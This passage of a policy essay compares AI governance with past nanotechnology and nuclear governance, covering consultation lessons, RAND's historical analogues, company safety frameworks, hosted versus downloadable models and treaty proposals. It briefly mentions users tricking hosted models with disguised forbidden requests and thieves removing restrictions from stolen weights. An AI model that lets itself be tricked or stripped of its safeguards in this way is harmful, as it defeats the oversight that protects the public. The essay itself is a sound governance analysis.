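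AI has arrived before molecular manufacturing. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that AI could speed up progress towards molecular manufacturing. It also warns that governance, which already struggles to keep pace with new technology, would fall further behind. If AI did speed up that progress, the early nanotechnology governance proposals might have to be tested on the technology they were written for.

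### Lessons from nanomaterials

The best case for learning from nanotechnology comes from the materials that people did make. In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology had been "the artificial intelligence of its time" and that AI developers were ignoring its lessons. Maynard had co-chaired a group of US agencies studying the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology.

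Maynard and Dudley recalled that nanotechnology had been in some danger of losing public support. Environmental groups disputed assurances that the products were safe, and extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers. Officials responded by bringing in people from outside the field, including activists, teachers and social scientists. Together they produced technical standards and partnerships, and the industry grew. In 2023, by contrast, the White House was mainly consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. Maynard and Dudley wanted AI policymakers to consult more widely and to start early, because people who don't know how a technology works may still understand how it will affect them.

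This advice is sensible, but it is hard to know how much the consultation achieved. Nanomaterials may have avoided a public backlash because most turned out to be fairly ordinary ingredients in ordinary products. The policy also dealt with harms that build up gradually, where a regulator can notice sick workers or damaged wildlife and tighten a rule. Maynard and Dudley compared fears about AI to fears of grey goo, but the measures they praised were not designed to prevent grey goo. Their evidence is relevant to biased hiring software or lost jobs, but much less relevant to an AI that nobody can control.

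The World Economic Forum's earlier article *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) draws a more specific lesson from the same period. It quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his side had "spent less time worrying about the 'ology'" and more on finding out which dangers were real. He thought they had probably lost ten years. "AI" is at least as broad a term as "nanotechnology", which covered both sunscreens and assemblers, and a rule that suited one of those would have made no sense for the other.

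Klaessig, who compared the path of driverless cars with those of nanotechnology and biotechnology, pointed out that biotechnologists and their regulators had studied much the same subjects, so the regulators could follow what companies told them. Nanotechnologists promised unique phenomena, which did not fit existing practice as easily. AI looks more like nanotechnology in this respect, at least where agencies have few people who have trained a large model.

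### The technologies that researchers chose instead

Researchers looking for precedents for AI have mostly studied technologies other than nanotechnology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance, and also because they differ so much from each other. Each has decades of results to examine, which molecular manufacturing lacks.

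Vermeer compared the four on several characteristics, and the first four rows of the table below are his. The last two rows, which are not his, apply his questions to molecular manufacturing, as its advocates imagined it, and to the largest AI models.

| Technology | Serious risks | Civilian and military uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical parts that can be controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
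| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (in the 1970s) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Molecular manufacturing | Yes | Yes | Only at first | Very few |
| Largest AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the chips |

On these measures, molecular manufacturing most resembles encryption, and the largest AI models most resemble nuclear technology. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption to stop it from spreading, but could not contain the algorithms or the free software that used them, and constitutional protection for free speech made the restrictions legally doubtful. Reynolds had expected a ban on nanotechnology to run into similar trouble. Vermeer advised caution about applying the encryption model to AI, but thought nuclear-style international control might suit AI that is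 dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. A small model that anyone can download is closer to encryption or genetic engineering.

The nuclear record also weakens Foresight's argument about the 99.99 per cent ban. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The controls were far from perfect, and a programme to share peaceful nuclear technology probably helped some countries towards a bomb, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. With replicators, though, a single evader might be enough to cause the harm that a ban was meant to prevent.

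Genetic engineering is a less comforting precedent now than when Foresight relied on it. Vermeer considered the 1970s moratorium a success, since the researchers were few and agreed about the risks. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. He had broken his country's regulations and was later sentenced to three years in prison. Reynolds had hoped that colleagues would notice misconduct that officials missed, but other researchers had known about this work and had not stopped it.

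Hatz's review discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord found that Soviet spies had obtained the project's secrets despite very strict security. He concluded that a leading AI project should not count on finishing its safety work just before it builds the most powerful systems, because rivals would be too close behind. Drexler's plan for democracies to hold a lead has the same weakness, because it depended on using that lead to prepare defences.

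### The old proposals beside AI governance in late 2026

Several current ways of governing AI resemble proposals that Foresight and CRN made at least twenty years ago. The comparisons below are made in hindsight and are not evidence that today's companies or officials borrowed from the nanotechnologists. Similar problems may simply have led to similar proposals.

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they would consider dangerous in a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the protections they intend to have in place before selling a model with those abilities. A company usually decides for itself whether it has met its own conditions, sometimes with help from outside testers. Foresight's 2004 scorecards had the same weakness, since developers scored themselves.

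The AI frameworks are stronger in that reaching a threshold is supposed to make the company act, whereas a low mark on a scorecard had no consequence. They also apply to people who actually have the technology. But a company can rewrite its framework when a competitor gets ahead, and the AI companies have no joint penalty comparable to Foresight's plan to deny tools, funding and partners to developers who refused its rules.

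Foresight hoped that its voluntary rules would eventually lead to enforceable ones. Something like this has started to happen with AI. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can still write a weak framework, but breaking the promises in it may be unlawful.

The hosted AI model most closely resembles CRN's restricted nanofactory. Customers send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, but they never hold the weights. The company can refuse a request, keep records and close an account, as CRN's authority could have refused a design or disabled a factory. A hosted model is easier to protect from its users because they can only send it requests, whereas CRN's plan would have given each owner physical possession of a factory and unlimited time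 to try to break its restrictions.

CRN's reviewers could have studied a design for weeks before any factory built it, whereas a hosted model has to respond within seconds. People regularly trick models by making a forbidden request look innocent. CRN's reviewers would have faced a slower version of this problem with weapons assembled from harmless blocks. CRN also wanted an international body to approve products, while an AI company sets most of the rules for its own model.

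A user who tricks a hosted model gets some forbidden answers, but someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can remove its restrictions, which is much more like obtaining an unrestricted nanofactory. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model, so nanotechnology may be the better comparison in this respect. Some developers also publish their weights deliberately. If nine of ten equally capable models are hosted and the tenth is free to download, anyone who dislikes the restrictions will use the tenth. A single exception can therefore defeat restrictions on AI models, even though Foresight gave too much weight to the few people who would evade a ban.

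Several recent proposals for governing AI resemble CRN's international administration. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, and MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt the most dangerous work. Another proposal in Hatz's review, "Chips for Peace", would have countries regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits and deny chips to states that stayed out. CRN also wanted to share the benefits of nanotechnology, but it had nothing as scarce as advanced chips to withhold.

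Most of these plans ask less of governments than CRN did. An inspector who checks other people's data centres has less power than an authority that approves every product. Some writers, though, have revived the idea of an international monopoly. Governments came closest to trying one in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international organisation would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

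That history suggests that the country in the lead would have resisted CRN's plan even if governments had believed in nanofactories. Any AI agreement between the United States and China faces the same problem, and as of late 2026 no international body can license an AI developer or shut one down. CRN wanted its agreements in force before the technology arrived. It is too late for that with AI, but negotiators can at least demonstrate existing systems to each other.
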